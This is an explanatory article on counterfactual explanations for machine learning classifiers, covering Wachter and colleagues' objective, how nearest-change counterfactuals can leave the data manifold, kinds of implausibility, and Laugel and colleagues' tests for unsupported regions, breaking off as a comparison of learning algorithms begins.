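# Implausible synthetic counterfactual explanations: how they arise, how they mislead and how they are detected

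## What a counterfactual explanation is and how it is made

A counterfactual explanation is a description of how the facts of a person's case would have had to differ for a machine learning model to reach another decision. In the standard example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 and adds that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave this example in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, a paper on European data protection law. They hoped such explanations would help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. Part of the appeal was also that a bank could give one without disclosing how its model works.

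The applicant on £45,000 does not have to be a real person. In most systems, an algorithm creates the second case by altering values in the first until the model's output changes. The resulting statement can be true of the model even if it describes a person, house or patient unlike any that has ever existed.

### Classifiers and decision boundaries

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "approve" and "refuse". *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who applies for a mortgage. The bank's classifier takes four features as input: her income, credit score, education and age. Its developers fitted it to training data, which are records of earlier applicants with the correct class for each. The fitted classifier returns a class for any combination of the four values, including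 combinations that no applicant has ever had.

Each applicant can be represented as a point in a space with one axis per feature. The classifier divides this input space into a region of approvals and a region of refusals, separated by the decision boundary. Alice's application, the query, lies in the refusal region. A counterfactual is a point in the approval region, and the explanation is the difference between the two points. For Alice, this might be 10,000 dollars more income or a master's degree.

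People can read some models directly, such as a short decision tree. For a large neural network, they usually rely on post-hoc explanations, which are derived from a finished model without making its inner workings readable. Counterfactual explanations are post-hoc, and many methods for finding them only need to submit inputs to the model and record the outputs.

### The objective of Wachter and colleagues

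Training a classifier is a search for internal weights that bring its outputs into line with known answers. Wachter and colleagues turned this search around. They hold the trained weights fixed and search over inputs, looking for an altered input $x'$ that gets the desired output and stays as near as possible to the query $x$:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

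Here $f(x')$ is the model's output for the altered input, for instance an approval score between 0 and 1, and $y'$ is the target output. The prediction term is the squared difference between them, which is zero when the output equals the target. The distance $d(x, x')$ grows as the altered input moves away from the query. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the prediction term counts relative to the distance.

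If the maximum over $\lambda$ is taken literally, only inputs that hit the target exactly are allowed, because with any remaining gap a larger $\lambda$ can make the total arbitrarily large. The nearest of the allowed inputs is chosen. No computer can raise $\lambda$ without limit, so in practice the algorithm solves for $x'$ with a modest $\lambda$, raises it, and solves again until the output is close enough. Suppose an applicant scores 0.3 and the target is 0.5, so the squared gap is 0.04. With $\lambda = 1$, leaving the application alone gives a total of 0.04, and only a tiny change could lower it. With $\lambda = 100$, leaving it alone gives a total of 4, while a change at distance 1.5 that reaches the target gives 1.5. A small gap usually remains. In the medical examples of Wachter and colleagues, which aim at a diabetes risk score of 0.5, the counterfactuals score 0.51. The search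 can also get stuck at a point that is better than its surroundings but not the best overall, so Wachter and colleagues start it from several random inputs and keep the best result.

The distance has to compare pounds with years and exam marks. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature $k$ by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD) and add up the results:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_{k} \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

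The MAD measures how widely a feature typically varies. It is the median of the gaps between each case's value and the feature's median over the dataset. For five applicants who earn £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £200,000, the median is £30,000, the gaps are £10,000, £5,000, £0, £10,000 and £170,000, and the MAD is £10,000. A rise from £30,000 to £45,000 therefore adds 1.5 to the distance. The highest earner has almost no influence on the MAD but raises the standard deviation to about £69,000.

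Adding up absolute changes, known as the $L_1$ norm, also tends to leave most features untouched. The search tends to settle on the few features that shift the prediction most for the size of the change. Squared changes would penalize one large change more than several small ones with the same total, and so spread the change across the whole application. An explanation that changes few features, such as "raise your income", is easier to understand than one that makes small adjustments to everything.

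### What the formula leaves out

No term in this objective requires the result to resemble a real case. The data affect it only through the MADs, which each describe a single feature and so don't show which values occur together.

Wachter and colleagues got impossible values in their first experiment. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and score on the law school entrance exam, the LSAT. They looked for changes that would give each student an average predicted grade. The data coded race as 0 for white and 1 for Black. With a plain squared distance and no scaling, the search returned race values such as 0.3, 0.9 and −1.0. When they forced race to be either 0 or 1, one student's counterfactual had a GPA of −1.6 and another's had 8.4. Scaling the distance by the MAD removed the impossible GPAs. The counterfactual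 that had the negative GPA now kept the student's original 3.7 and had an LSAT score of 32.4 instead of 48. Race still took values like 0.1 and 0.2 until they fixed its value by hand.

These repairs constrain each feature separately, so a cap can exclude a negative grade but not a combination of two ordinary values that never occur in the same person. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that their method treats features as independent. They argued that this suits a person checking a record for isolated errors, and that an accurate causal model of all the features would be very hard to build and explain. They also warned, with image classifiers in mind, that it matters at least as much for a counterfactual to come from a "possible world" as to be close to the query, but their formula enforces only closeness.

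Later researchers treat this as the method's main gap. Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) write in *CEL*, a benchmark of 14 counterfactual methods on 18 datasets, that the two original criteria alone often lead to unrealistic explanations. In their results for classifiers, Wachter's method is among those whose counterfactuals are closer to the original case but may fall where real cases are sparse. On tasks where the model predicts a number instead of a class, however, the method's counterfactuals lay in denser parts of the data than those of the only other method they tested. The objective does not control plausibility, so how often the counterfactuals are plausible depends on the model and the data.

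### Validity, proximity, sparsity and the data manifold

The literature has settled on names for what a counterfactual should achieve. Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2025) give representative definitions in their paper on the *counterfactuals* software package.

- **Validity** means that the model really does give the altered input the desired prediction.
- **Proximity** is closeness to the query under a chosen distance. The MAD-weighted sum above is one such distance. Dandl and colleagues use another, the Gower distance, which divides each numerical change by the feature's full range, counts any change of category as 1, and averages over all features.
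- **Sparsity** concerns how many features change, whatever the size of the change. By a convention that can confuse, a lower count is better, and a "sparse" counterfactual alters few features.
- **Plausibility** is likeness to real cases, which Dandl and colleagues express as closeness to the data manifold.

The data manifold is the part of input space where real cases occur. It is usually far smaller than the whole space because features constrain one another. For example, education and a long credit history both take years, so they limit how young an applicant can be. A bank's classifier will still score a nineteen-year-old with a doctorate and thirty years of repayments, although no such applicant could exist. Researchers can't observe the manifold directly, so they must estimate whether a new point belongs to it from a finite sample, the training data.

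A counterfactual can do well on the first three properties and badly on the fourth. Verma and colleagues illustrate this by drawing two paths from one query across the decision boundary. Both paths end at valid counterfactuals, but only the longer one follows the manifold.

### Real cases as counterfactuals

Smyth and Keane (2021), in *A Few Good Counterfactuals*, define a native counterfactual as a case already in the dataset that resembles the query and belongs to the other class. A synthetic counterfactual is one that an algorithm builds by changing feature values. A native counterfactual is guaranteed to be plausible because it is a real case, but it can still make a poor explanation.

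In *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, Keane and Smyth (2020) use data on blood alcohol to show why. They imagine a phone app that tells a party guest he is over the limit for driving and explains the result by citing the case of someone who was under it.

| Feature | Query | "Good" counterfactual | "Bad" counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 80 kg | 80 kg | 80 kg |
| Duration of drinking | 1 hour | 1.5 hours | 3 hours |
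| Gender | Male | Male | Female |
| Stomach | Empty | Empty | Full |
| Units of alcohol | 6 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Blood alcohol | Over the limit | Under | Under |

The "good" case differs in one feature and shows the guest that he would have been under the limit if he had spread the same drinks over another half hour. The "bad" case comes from the same data and is no less plausible, but it differs in four features, so he cannot tell whether the time, the meal or the driver's sex made the difference. "Good" here means sparse, which Keane and Smyth define as differing in at most two features. They took the idea from experiments on how people learn unfamiliar categories, and noted that nobody had specifically tested whether people prefer sparse counterfactuals in explanations of AI systems.

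They then counted how often such cases occur in 20 datasets from a public repository, all commonly used by researchers in their field. They compared pairs of cases from different classes and recorded how many features differed. In 19 of the datasets, less than 1% of pairs differed in at most two features. The exception was the blood-alcohol data, at 1.5%. In the German credit data, which describe loan applicants by 20 features, 99.9% of about 177,000 pairs differed in five or more.

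Part of this scarcity comes from the counting rule, as Keane and Smyth themselves point out. They required exact matches, so incomes of £30,000 and £30,001 count as different, and almost every pair of cases will differ on almost every continuous feature. When they treated values within about 1% of each other as equal, they found more good counterfactuals, but the fraction typically stayed very low.

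The share of pairs that are good also understates the share of people who could receive an explanation, since a query needs only one good partner. In the Abalone data, which has measurements of 4,177 shellfish, each animal has roughly 3,700 counterparts in other classes. If every animal had exactly one good counterfactual, good pairs would be under 0.03% of the total and would appear in the count as 0%. The share of cases is therefore more informative, and Keane and Smyth report it for some datasets. With a small matching tolerance, just over 20% of the Abalone cases have a good native counterfactual. The average across the five datasets in their second experiment is about 11%, which is much higher than the count of pairs suggests but leaves roughly nine queries in ten without one.

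A bank cannot tell nine in ten refused applicants that it has no explanation for them. It could relax the two-feature limit and return the nearest real case however many features differ, as a method called WhatIf does. Dandl and colleagues compared WhatIf with two synthetic methods on six datasets. WhatIf's counterfactuals stayed close to the training data but, as expected, they changed more features and lay farther from the query on average than the synthetic ones did.

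Perturbation avoids the shortage of good native cases because it alters the query itself, step by step, and can try values that no record contains. Keane and Smyth suggest that this shortage may be why perturbation came to dominate. That is a conjecture, since Wachter and colleagues had published their method three years before the count and recommended it partly because standard tools could compute it easily. But the shortage does explain why researchers who disliked perturbation could not just use cases already in the data, and why Keane and Smyth adapted native cases into new ones.

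Counterfactuals made by perturbation lack the guarantee that came with a real case. According to *Ensemble of Counterfactual Explainers* (2023), most current systems generate synthetic counterfactuals, and these may break known relations between features. Even a single value can reveal that a counterfactual is invented, as in an explanation Smyth and Keane mention, that a house would fetch a higher price if it had 2.32 bedrooms.

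## Why the smallest change can leave the data behind

A classifier returns a class even for inputs unlike any real case. Developers rarely see how it classifies such inputs, because they test it on held-out records from the same population as the training data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical taxonomy of methods that score feature importance, describes a model's behaviour far from the data manifold as extrapolation. This usually does little harm in prediction, because hardly any applicants have such inputs. But a counterfactual search submits inputs that nobody has ever had and keeps the one nearest the original input that gets the desired class.

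The search also treats features as independent. In reality, someone who earns £15,000 more has often changed jobs, along with their hours, employer and perhaps address. Wachter and colleagues mention varying income and career together to keep the result realistic, but a designer has to know about that link and add it to the search.

### Pockets near the data and extrapolation far from it

In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) illustrate two ways a classifier can go wrong where it has no data. They trained two classifiers on a two-feature version of the iris dataset, a standard collection of flower measurements. Both classified 78% of the held-out flowers correctly. The random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, assigned a small square in the middle of one class's region to another class. The support vector classifier, which draws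 smooth curved boundaries, assigned a corner of the space far from any training flower to one of the classes.

A forest can produce such a pocket even when the data contain no odd cases. A decision tree divides the space into boxes by cutting on one feature at a time and gives each box a single class. The boxes extend well beyond the cases that led to the cuts. Suppose one tree in a forest of three approves everyone in a band of incomes because of some approved applicants at one end of it, and a second tree approves everyone in a band of ages for a similar reason. Where the bands overlap, two of the three trees vote for approval, even if the bank has never approved anyone there. For a refused applicant just outside the overlap, moving into it is the smallest change that reverses the decision. Laugel and colleagues found a pocket with no training case of its class in a three-tree forest that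 was right on 98% of held-out points, so high accuracy does not rule pockets out.

Models extrapolate because a decision boundary that fits the data also has to continue beyond them, where its shape depends mostly on the type of model. A linear boundary continues in a straight line, while the boundary of a support vector classifier may curve back and enclose a region that contains no cases.

A counterfactual's faults depend partly on what the search looks for. In *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) compared Growing Spheres, which looks for the nearest point where the prediction changes, with HCLS, which looks for the most confident prediction within a set distance. For one flower, the HCLS counterfactual was 13 times as far from the nearest correctly classified training flower of its class as that training flower was from its own nearest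 neighbour. For the Growing Spheres counterfactual, this ratio was only 0.8. Such remote results were exceptions even for HCLS, since 87% of its counterfactuals had a ratio below 3.

In a second test, the researchers trained a classifier that formed two small regions with no training flowers in them. For a nearby flower, both methods returned a counterfactual inside one of these regions. Overall, 17.8% of the counterfactuals in the test had no connection to training data. The researchers chose the classifier's settings to make the problem appear, so this percentage is weak evidence of how common it is in practice.

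### A worked example with two features

The smallest change can move an input away from the data even when the classifier has no faults such as pockets or stray extrapolations. An example with two features is enough to show this.

Suppose a bank records each applicant's income, $x_1$, and monthly spending, $x_2$. Both are standardized, which means that 0 is the average and −1 is one standard deviation below it. People who earn more also spend more, with a correlation of 0.9, and the two features follow a joint normal distribution. The bank approves an application if

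$$x_1 - 0.5\,x_2 \ge 0.5$$

About 20% of the population qualifies. The query is an applicant at (−1, −1), with low income and low spending. Her score is −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, which is 1 below the threshold.

The shortest straight line from the query to the decision boundary meets it at a right angle, so it runs in the direction of the weights, (1, −0.5). A step of length $t$ times these weights raises the score by $t(1^2 + 0.5^2) = 1.25\,t$. To gain 1 point, $t$ must be 0.8:

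$$(-1, -1) + 0.8 \times (1, -0.5) = (-0.2, -1.4)$$

The distance is $\sqrt{0.8^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.89$. The applicant learns that she would have got the loan with a higher income and lower spending.

The combination of these two values is rare, although neither is unusual by itself. About 42% of people earn less than −0.2, and 8% spend less than −1.4. But people with an income of −0.2 spend 0.9 × (−0.2) = −0.18 on average, and only about 1 in 400 of them spends as little as −1.4.

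The Mahalanobis distance captures this. It measures how far a point lies from the average relative to how the data spread in that direction. Nguyen Thanh, Giang Thi Thu and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Reduced MILP with Local Outlier Factor Modeling for Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, use it for credit decisions. They give it as a distance between any two points. Measured from the average $\mu$ and squared, it is

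$$d_M^2(x) = (x - \mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, a table of each feature's variance and of how each pair of features varies together. For two standardized features with correlation $\rho$, the formula becomes

$$d_M^2(x) = \frac{x_1^2 - 2\rho\, x_1 x_2 + x_2^2}{1 - \rho^2}$$

The middle term does the work. With a positive correlation, it shortens the distance when both features are on the same side of their averages and lengthens it when they are on opposite sides. It also shortens it less when one feature is far from average and the other close to it, as in the counterfactual. With $\rho = 0.9$ the denominator is 0.19, and the two points come out as follows:

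$$\text{query: } \frac{1 - 1.8 + 1}{0.19} = 1.05 \qquad \text{nearest flip: } \frac{0.04 - 0.504 + 1.96}{0.19} = 7.87$$

In a normal distribution with two features, the share of people whose squared distance is at least $D$ equals $e^{-D/2}$. That share is 59% for the query and 2% for the counterfactual, so the search has turned a fairly ordinary applicant into quite an unusual one.

A more typical applicant could also have just qualified. The point on the boundary with the smallest Mahalanobis distance lies in the direction of the covariance matrix multiplied by the weights:

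$$\Sigma w = (1 - 0.45,\; 0.9 - 0.5) = (0.55,\; 0.40)$$

This vector has a score of 0.35. Scaling it up to reach 0.5 gives (0.79, 0.57).

| Point | Income | Spending | Distance from query | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Share of people at least as far out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1.05 | 59% |
| Nearest flip | −0.2 | −1.4 | 0.89 | 7.87 | 2% |
| Nearest flip by income alone | 0 | −1 | 1.00 | 5.26 | 7% |
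| Most typical point on the boundary | 0.79 | 0.57 | 2.38 | 0.71 | 70% |

The distance used by Wachter and colleagues would give the third row, because it favours changing only income, which has twice the weight of spending. The result is less unusual than the nearest flip by straight-line distance, but still far from typical.

The nearest counterfactual lowers spending, because the model counts spending against an applicant at any fixed income. But the people the bank approves mostly have high incomes, and they also spend more than average. A counterfactual that moves towards them raises both features and is more than twice as far from the applicant. *DACE* (Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues, 2020) blamed unrealistic suggestions on neglecting such correlations and the risk of producing outliers, and included the Mahalanobis distance in the search itself.

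### Why a better classifier does not help

The example did not depend on a badly trained model. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, proved a related result for a classifier that makes the fewest errors possible. In their setting, one feature carries the signal mixed with noise. The other carries only noise, which is correlated with the noise in the first, and is statistically independent of the correct class. For example, a forehead thermometer's readings might drift with room temperature, which a second thermometer measures separately. Room temperature is unrelated to who has a fever, yet subtracting it makes the forehead reading more accurate. Statisticians call a feature like room temperature a suppressor variable.

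Wilming and colleagues showed that the smallest change that flips the model's decision always also changes the suppressor variable, unless the noise in the two features is uncorrelated. In their plotted example, the correlation is 0.8 and the two features' weights are almost equal in size, so the flip moves the irrelevant feature about as far as the relevant one. Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix, as in the loan example, gives a direction that leaves the irrelevant feature unchanged. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds that changing such a feature can have no effect on the real outcome. For example, heating the room may change the model's prediction without curing a patient's fever.

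Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024) give a more general explanation in *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*. For a linear model with normally distributed data, they rewrote the usual objective, a prediction term plus a squared distance, as a probability distribution over possible counterfactuals. The distance term becomes a bell curve centred on the query, and the distribution of the real data does not appear in it. Under common settings, the whole distribution of counterfactuals can lie where real cases almost never occur. Drawing several counterfactuals instead of one then doesn't help, because they all come from that same region.

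The pattern also appears in data with many more features. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) reproduces two counterfactuals for a recording of brain activity. The native one is at a distance of 38.3 from the query. The one made by Wachter and colleagues' method is at a distance of only 3.9, but it contains a sudden spike, and an outlier test places it outside the data distribution. Keane and colleagues doubt that users would find either counterfactual plausible. The example is a single recording, chosen to illustrate the point.

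### Four senses of "implausible"

Researchers use "plausible" to mean several different things. Keane and colleagues reviewed 100 counterfactual methods and found that some authors use the word for counterfactuals that are close to the query, others for those that use suitable features, and others for those that fit the data distribution or come from the training data. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) covers methods for recourse, the actions a person can take to get a better decision. It distinguishes three kinds of plausibility: admissible values, likely states and closeness to real cases. It treats what a person is able to do as a separate question.

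A counterfactual may be called "implausible" for at least four reasons. It may contain an impossible value. It may combine possible values in an improbable way. It may lie in an unsupported region, where there is no correctly predicted training case of the class the model assigns. Or it may require a change that the person concerned cannot make. Some cases show that a counterfactual can have one of these faults without having them all.

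| Counterfactual | Impossible value? | Improbable combination? | No supporting cases? | Change the person can't make? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A salary of −£5,000 | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes |
| A salary of $1 million, all else unchanged | No | Yes | Not with a linear model | Almost always |
| Age 45 instead of 30 | No | Usually not | Usually not | Yes |
| A pocket in a random forest | No | Not necessarily | Yes | Depends on the change |
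| A rare but real applicant from the training data | No | Yes | Not if the model classifies the case correctly | Depends on the change |

**Impossible values.** Laugel and colleagues give the example of a bank that tells a customer he was refused because he needs to earn a negative amount of money. A linear rule can easily produce this result. Suppose a charity awards a grant when income plus a tenth of savings is below £20,000. If an applicant has savings of £250,000 and the search changes only his income, it has to lower that income below −£5,000. The region is still supported, because a straight line runs from this impossible person to a real recipient with a modest income and few savings, and the rule awards the grant at every point along it.

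Checking each feature's range would catch this error, provided that someone knows what the numbers mean, since some features, such as a sole trader's profit, can be negative. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (Russell, 2019) describes a credit dataset with a column for the months since an applicant's last missed payment. In that column, 7 means seven months, −7 means that the question does not apply, for example because the applicant has never missed a payment, and −9 means that no credit record exists. A value of −3 is therefore invalid even though −7 is valid. Developers often give each code its own yes-or-no column, and a search can then set several of these columns to yes at once, producing an impossible record.

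An impossible value is the extreme case of an improbable one because its probability is zero, but analysts have to estimate probabilities from the data, and the estimate for an impossible value can be above zero. For example, a normal curve fitted to salaries gives negative salaries a positive probability. Checking that a value is close to real cases doesn't always rule out impossible values either, as with the house that has a fractional number of bedrooms.

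**Improbable combinations.** The loan applicant at (−0.2, −1.4) is one example. Another is a shop assistant whose counterfactual has a salary of a million dollars but the same job, savings and address. Some people do earn a million dollars, but this combination is improbable. With a linear model, the counterfactual also has support, because approved applicants with more ordinary salaries lie in the same region.

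It is hard to set a cutoff for implausibility because some real people are unusual. Among 10,000 applicants in the worked example, about 195 would lie at least as far from the average as the nearest point that flips the decision. A cutoff at that distance would label all of them implausible, although they are real. Laugel and colleagues are more lenient, arguing in their discussion of post-hoc counterfactuals that one nearby real case of the right class should be enough. That protects unusual people, but it also means that a single freak record can make whatever the algorithm places next to it count as plausible.

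**Unsupported regions.** A random forest can predict one class in a small pocket surrounded by real cases of the other class. A counterfactual in that pocket can have unremarkable values in an unremarkable combination, so a measure of distance to the data as a whole would not flag it. Laugel and colleagues require a path from the counterfactual to a correctly predicted training case of the same class, along which the prediction never changes. They regard this requirement as complementary to closeness. By their account, logistic regression, a common linear classifier, has no unsupported regions, so the loan applicant at (−0.2, −1.4) would pass their test despite being a one-in-fifty oddity.

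A plausible counterfactual can still depend on a change that the person cannot make. "You would have been approved at 45" describes an ordinary applicant, but a 30-year-old could only act on it by waiting fifteen years, during which much else will change. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* gives the example of a Middle Eastern doctoral student who is refused a visa to attend a conference in the United States. Students from other countries with similar records may well have got one, so a counterfactual with a different birthplace is plausible, but the student cannot change where they were born. The survey distinguishes between features that never change, such as birthplace, features that change only as a result of something else, such as a credit score, and features that people can alter directly, such as a bank balance.

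Whether this last complaint matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. Advice is useless if following it would mean changing one's age or birthplace. But for someone who wants to contest a decision, learning that one of these changed the outcome may be more useful than anything else. Williams and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier work that explanations built around the features easiest to change may hide a model's reliance on fixed characteristics.

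Current methods treat the complaints separately. Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan (2026), in *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions*, call a counterfactual feasible if it leaves fixed features unchanged, changes others only in the permitted direction and respects known causal rules. They define plausibility separately, as realism among people with favourable outcomes. The million-dollar salary shows why both are needed, since a rule that lets income rise does not limit how far it can rise. *FCx* (2026) uses separate penalties for broken causal rules, for features that fail to vary together as they should, and for isolation from dense parts of the data.

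Satisfying one requirement can make another harder to meet. If the loan applicant cannot raise her income, she has to gain the whole point by cutting spending from −1 to −3. This change is in a permitted direction, but it puts her at a squared Mahalanobis distance of (1 − 5.4 + 9) / 0.19 = 24.2, and only about one person in 180,000 lies that far out. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) reports a similar effect in partly simulated loan data. When people were willing to change two features instead of one, the recommendations were more plausible and more often valid. Dropping the plausibility requirement yielded valid recommendations for far more people, but the recommendations were less realistic and took more effort to carry out.

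## Testing whether training data support a counterfactual

A counterfactual can look ordinary even when it lies in an isolated pocket of a random forest's predictions. Detecting the fault therefore requires the training records and the model's predictions for inputs between those records and the counterfactual. Laugel and colleagues designed a test that uses both in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*.

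They had in mind a physician whose diagnostic tool gives an explanation that no existing medical case supports. They accept that a classifier must generalize to inputs it has never seen, but they object to explaining one of its predictions with another that may be an accident of training.

### A path that never crosses the boundary

Let $f$ be the classifier, $e$ the counterfactual and $a$ a training case. The case $a$ justifies $e$ if the model predicts the class of $a$ correctly, gives $e$ the same class, and keeps to that class along some continuous path between them. Formally, there must be a continuous function $h$ from the interval $[0,1]$ into the input space with

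$$h(0) = a, \qquad h(1) = e, \qquad f(h(t)) = f(e) \ \text{ for every } t \in [0,1]$$

The path may bend, and the points along it need not be real cases. A counterfactual lies in an unsupported region if no such path connects it to any correctly predicted training case.

Requiring the training record to be correctly predicted keeps the model's mistakes from counting as evidence. If the model approves a past applicant whom the bank refused, that record cannot support an approval. This works only if the training labels are right, an assumption Laugel states explicitly in the English-language doctoral thesis *Interprétabilité locale post-hoc des modèles de classification "boîtes noires"* (2020). Laugel argues that the training data represent what the user already knows and trusts, and that an unbroken path lets the user extend this trust to the counterfactual.

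The definition does not identify the records that caused a prediction. To find those, a developer would have to change or remove records and retrain the model.

### From a path to a chain of samples

No program can check every point on every possible path. Laugel and colleagues therefore replace the path with an ε-chain, a finite sequence of inputs $e_0, e_1, \dots, e_N$ that starts at the counterfactual and ends at the training case:

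$$e_0 = e, \qquad e_N = a, \qquad d(e_i, e_{i+1}) < \varepsilon, \qquad f(e_i) = f(e)$$

Each step is shorter than ε, and the model gives every point in the chain the same class. The procedure generates the intermediate points artificially and has the model classify them. A smaller ε makes it harder for the chain to jump over a strip of the other class and brings the chain closer to a continuous path.

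DBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm, can find these chains. Its two settings are a radius ε and *minPts*, the number of points that must lie within ε of a point for it to count as the core of a cluster. With *minPts* set to 2, counting the point itself, one neighbour is enough, so a cluster is a set of points that can be linked by steps of at most ε. If the algorithm receives only points that the model assigns to the same class, two of them are in the same cluster exactly when a chain through the sample joins them.

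### Local Risk Assessment

Local Risk Assessment, the first of the two procedures built on this idea, searches for unsupported regions around a query without using any method for generating counterfactuals.

For example, suppose a model with one feature approves every input from 3 to 4 and from 7 to 10, and refuses everything else. The training data contain two approved applicants, at 8 and 9, and the model predicts both correctly. The query is a refused applicant at 2.

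1. The procedure finds the nearest correctly predicted training case of another class. Here it is the applicant at 8, at a distance of 6, so the search covers everything within 6 of the query, from −4 to 8. The applicant at 8 is already a justified counterfactual, so there is no need to look farther away for one.
2. It draws a large number of points uniformly from this range and submits them to the model. With 1,200 points, about 100 fall between 3 and 4 and about 100 between 7 and 8. These are the approvals, and the procedure drops the rest.
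3. It clusters the approvals together with the applicant at 8. With ε set to 0.1, there are two clusters, because no chain of such short steps can cross the refusals between 4 and 7. The cluster that contains the applicant at 8 is justified.
4. It then checks whether the other cluster connects to a training case outside the range. The next approved applicant is at 9, at a distance of 7, so the procedure samples the layer between distances 6 and 7, which consists of the stretches from −5 to −4 and from 8 to 9. Any path out of the original range has to pass through this layer. The cluster between 3 and 4 gains no points there, so it is closed off and unsupported. A cluster that did gain points would stay in play for the next layer, up to the last training case of its class.

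The procedure ends with two counts of points from the original range, $n_U$ for unjustified and $n_J$ for justified ones, and turns them into two scores:

$$S = 1 \text{ if } n_U > 0, \text{ otherwise } 0 \qquad\qquad R = \frac{n_U}{n_U + n_J}$$

For the applicant at 2, $S = 1$ and $R = 100/200 = 0.5$. $S$ indicates whether the procedure found any unsupported region, however small. $R$ estimates the fraction of the other class's region within range that is unsupported.

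$R$ is not the probability that a given method will fail. In the example, the smallest change that wins approval is from 2 to 3, so a method that looks for the smallest change will always end up in the unsupported region. The nearest justified counterfactual is at 7, five times as far away.

### How often unsupported regions lay nearby

Laugel and colleagues ran this procedure on four datasets. Iris (flower measurements) and half-moons (an artificial set of two interlocking crescents) are small. The other two describe housing in Boston and reoffending among criminal defendants. They trained a random forest of 200 trees on 70% of each dataset and examined the remaining 30%. For Boston, they also trained a support vector classifier to check that the problem was not limited to random forests.

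| Dataset and classifier | Share of cases with an unsupported region nearby (mean $S$) | Mean $R$ (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Iris, forest | 41% | 0.05% (0.04) |
| Half-moons, forest | 37% | 7.01% (17.1) |
| Boston, forest | 63% | 16.0% (25.2) |
| Boston, support vector | 29% | 6.1% (13.6) |
| Recidivism, forest | 81% | 26.6% (30.8) |

Between 29% and 81% of the cases had an unsupported region within range. A few such regions could account for these percentages, because one region can lie within range of many queries. The search range is also wider for cases far from the other class, which makes finding an unsupported region more likely. For every dataset except iris, the standard deviations are larger than the means, so the risk is very uneven, with many cases facing little and some facing a lot.

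### Whether generators land in them

A nearby pocket matters only if the counterfactual falls inside it, so the other procedure, Vulnerability Evaluation, tests a finished counterfactual. It works in much the same way, but starts its search from the counterfactual and looks for training cases of the same class.

In the example, the counterfactual is at 3 and the nearest approved applicant is at 8, so the procedure samples points within a distance of 5, from −2 to 8. It finds 3 and 8 in different clusters, so it widens the search to reach the applicant at 9. It still finds no link and gives the counterfactual a justification score $J$ of 0. A counterfactual at 7.5 would have scored 1.

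Laugel and colleagues tested the nearest-point search Growing Spheres, the confidence-seeking HCLS, and LORE. They set the HCLS distance limit far enough to include the nearest training case of another class, so a justified answer was always within the limit. LORE fits a small decision tree to points sampled around the query and extracts a rule that changes few features. Laugel and colleagues modified it to return a single point instead.

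They used only queries with $R$ of at least 0.25. The table gives the share of counterfactuals that were justified.

| Dataset and classifier | HCLS | Growing Spheres | LORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, forest | 63% | 63% | 70% |
| Half-moons, forest | 83% | 67% | 83% |
| Boston, support vector | 95% | 93% | 100% |
| Boston, forest | 86% | 84% | 100% |
| Recidivism, forest | 94% | 94% | 98% |

The share of people with an unsupported region nearby must be kept separate from the share of counterfactuals that fall into one. In the recidivism dataset, 81% of defendants had such a region nearby, but even for the defendants at highest risk, only 2% to 6% of the counterfactuals fell into one.

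The threshold also provides a baseline. For a query with $R$ of at least 0.25, a point drawn at random from the other class's region within range would be unjustified at least a quarter of the time. On the Boston and recidivism data, all three methods produced unjustified counterfactuals less often than that. On half-moons, a third of Growing Spheres' counterfactuals were unjustified. Neither table gives an overall failure rate, because the researchers did not test queries below the threshold or report how many were above it.

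The iris results are inconsistent. If the mean $R$ was 0.05%, no flower could have come near the 25% threshold, because a single flower with an $R$ of 25% in the test set of about 45 would have raised the mean to 0.56%. The entry may be a fraction rather than a percentage. Laugel's thesis gives the same scores as fractions, with 0.07 for half-moons instead of 7.01%. If so, the mean for iris would be 5% with a standard deviation of 4%, and still only one or two flowers could be above the threshold. The iris row in the second table is therefore almost no evidence, and without it the lowest figure is 67%.

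*Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) merges these results into a different claim, that Laugel's group showed such methods could result, for some domains, in "30% of explanations being out-of-distribution". Two results in the conference paper come close to that number. Under the support vector classifier, 29% of the Boston cases had an unsupported region nearby, and 30% of LORE's counterfactuals for at-risk iris flowers were unjustified. Neither figure measures how many counterfactuals are out of distribution, because an unjustified counterfactual can lie in the middle of the data, as in a random forest's pocket, and a justified one can lie far outside them.

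### Which learning algorithms are most exposed

The conference paper relied mostly on random forests. In a follow-up, *Unjustified Classification Regions and Counterfactual Explanations In Machine Learning*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) compared learning algorithms and concluded that the choice of algorithm heavily influences the risk. Laugel's thesis, which covers the same work, gives results for five classifiers on six datasets. XGBoost, like a random forest, combines many decision trees. Naive Bayes treats the features as independent within each class, and k-nearest neighbours classifies an input by a vote among the closest training cases. The figures are again the share of cases with an unsupported region nearby.

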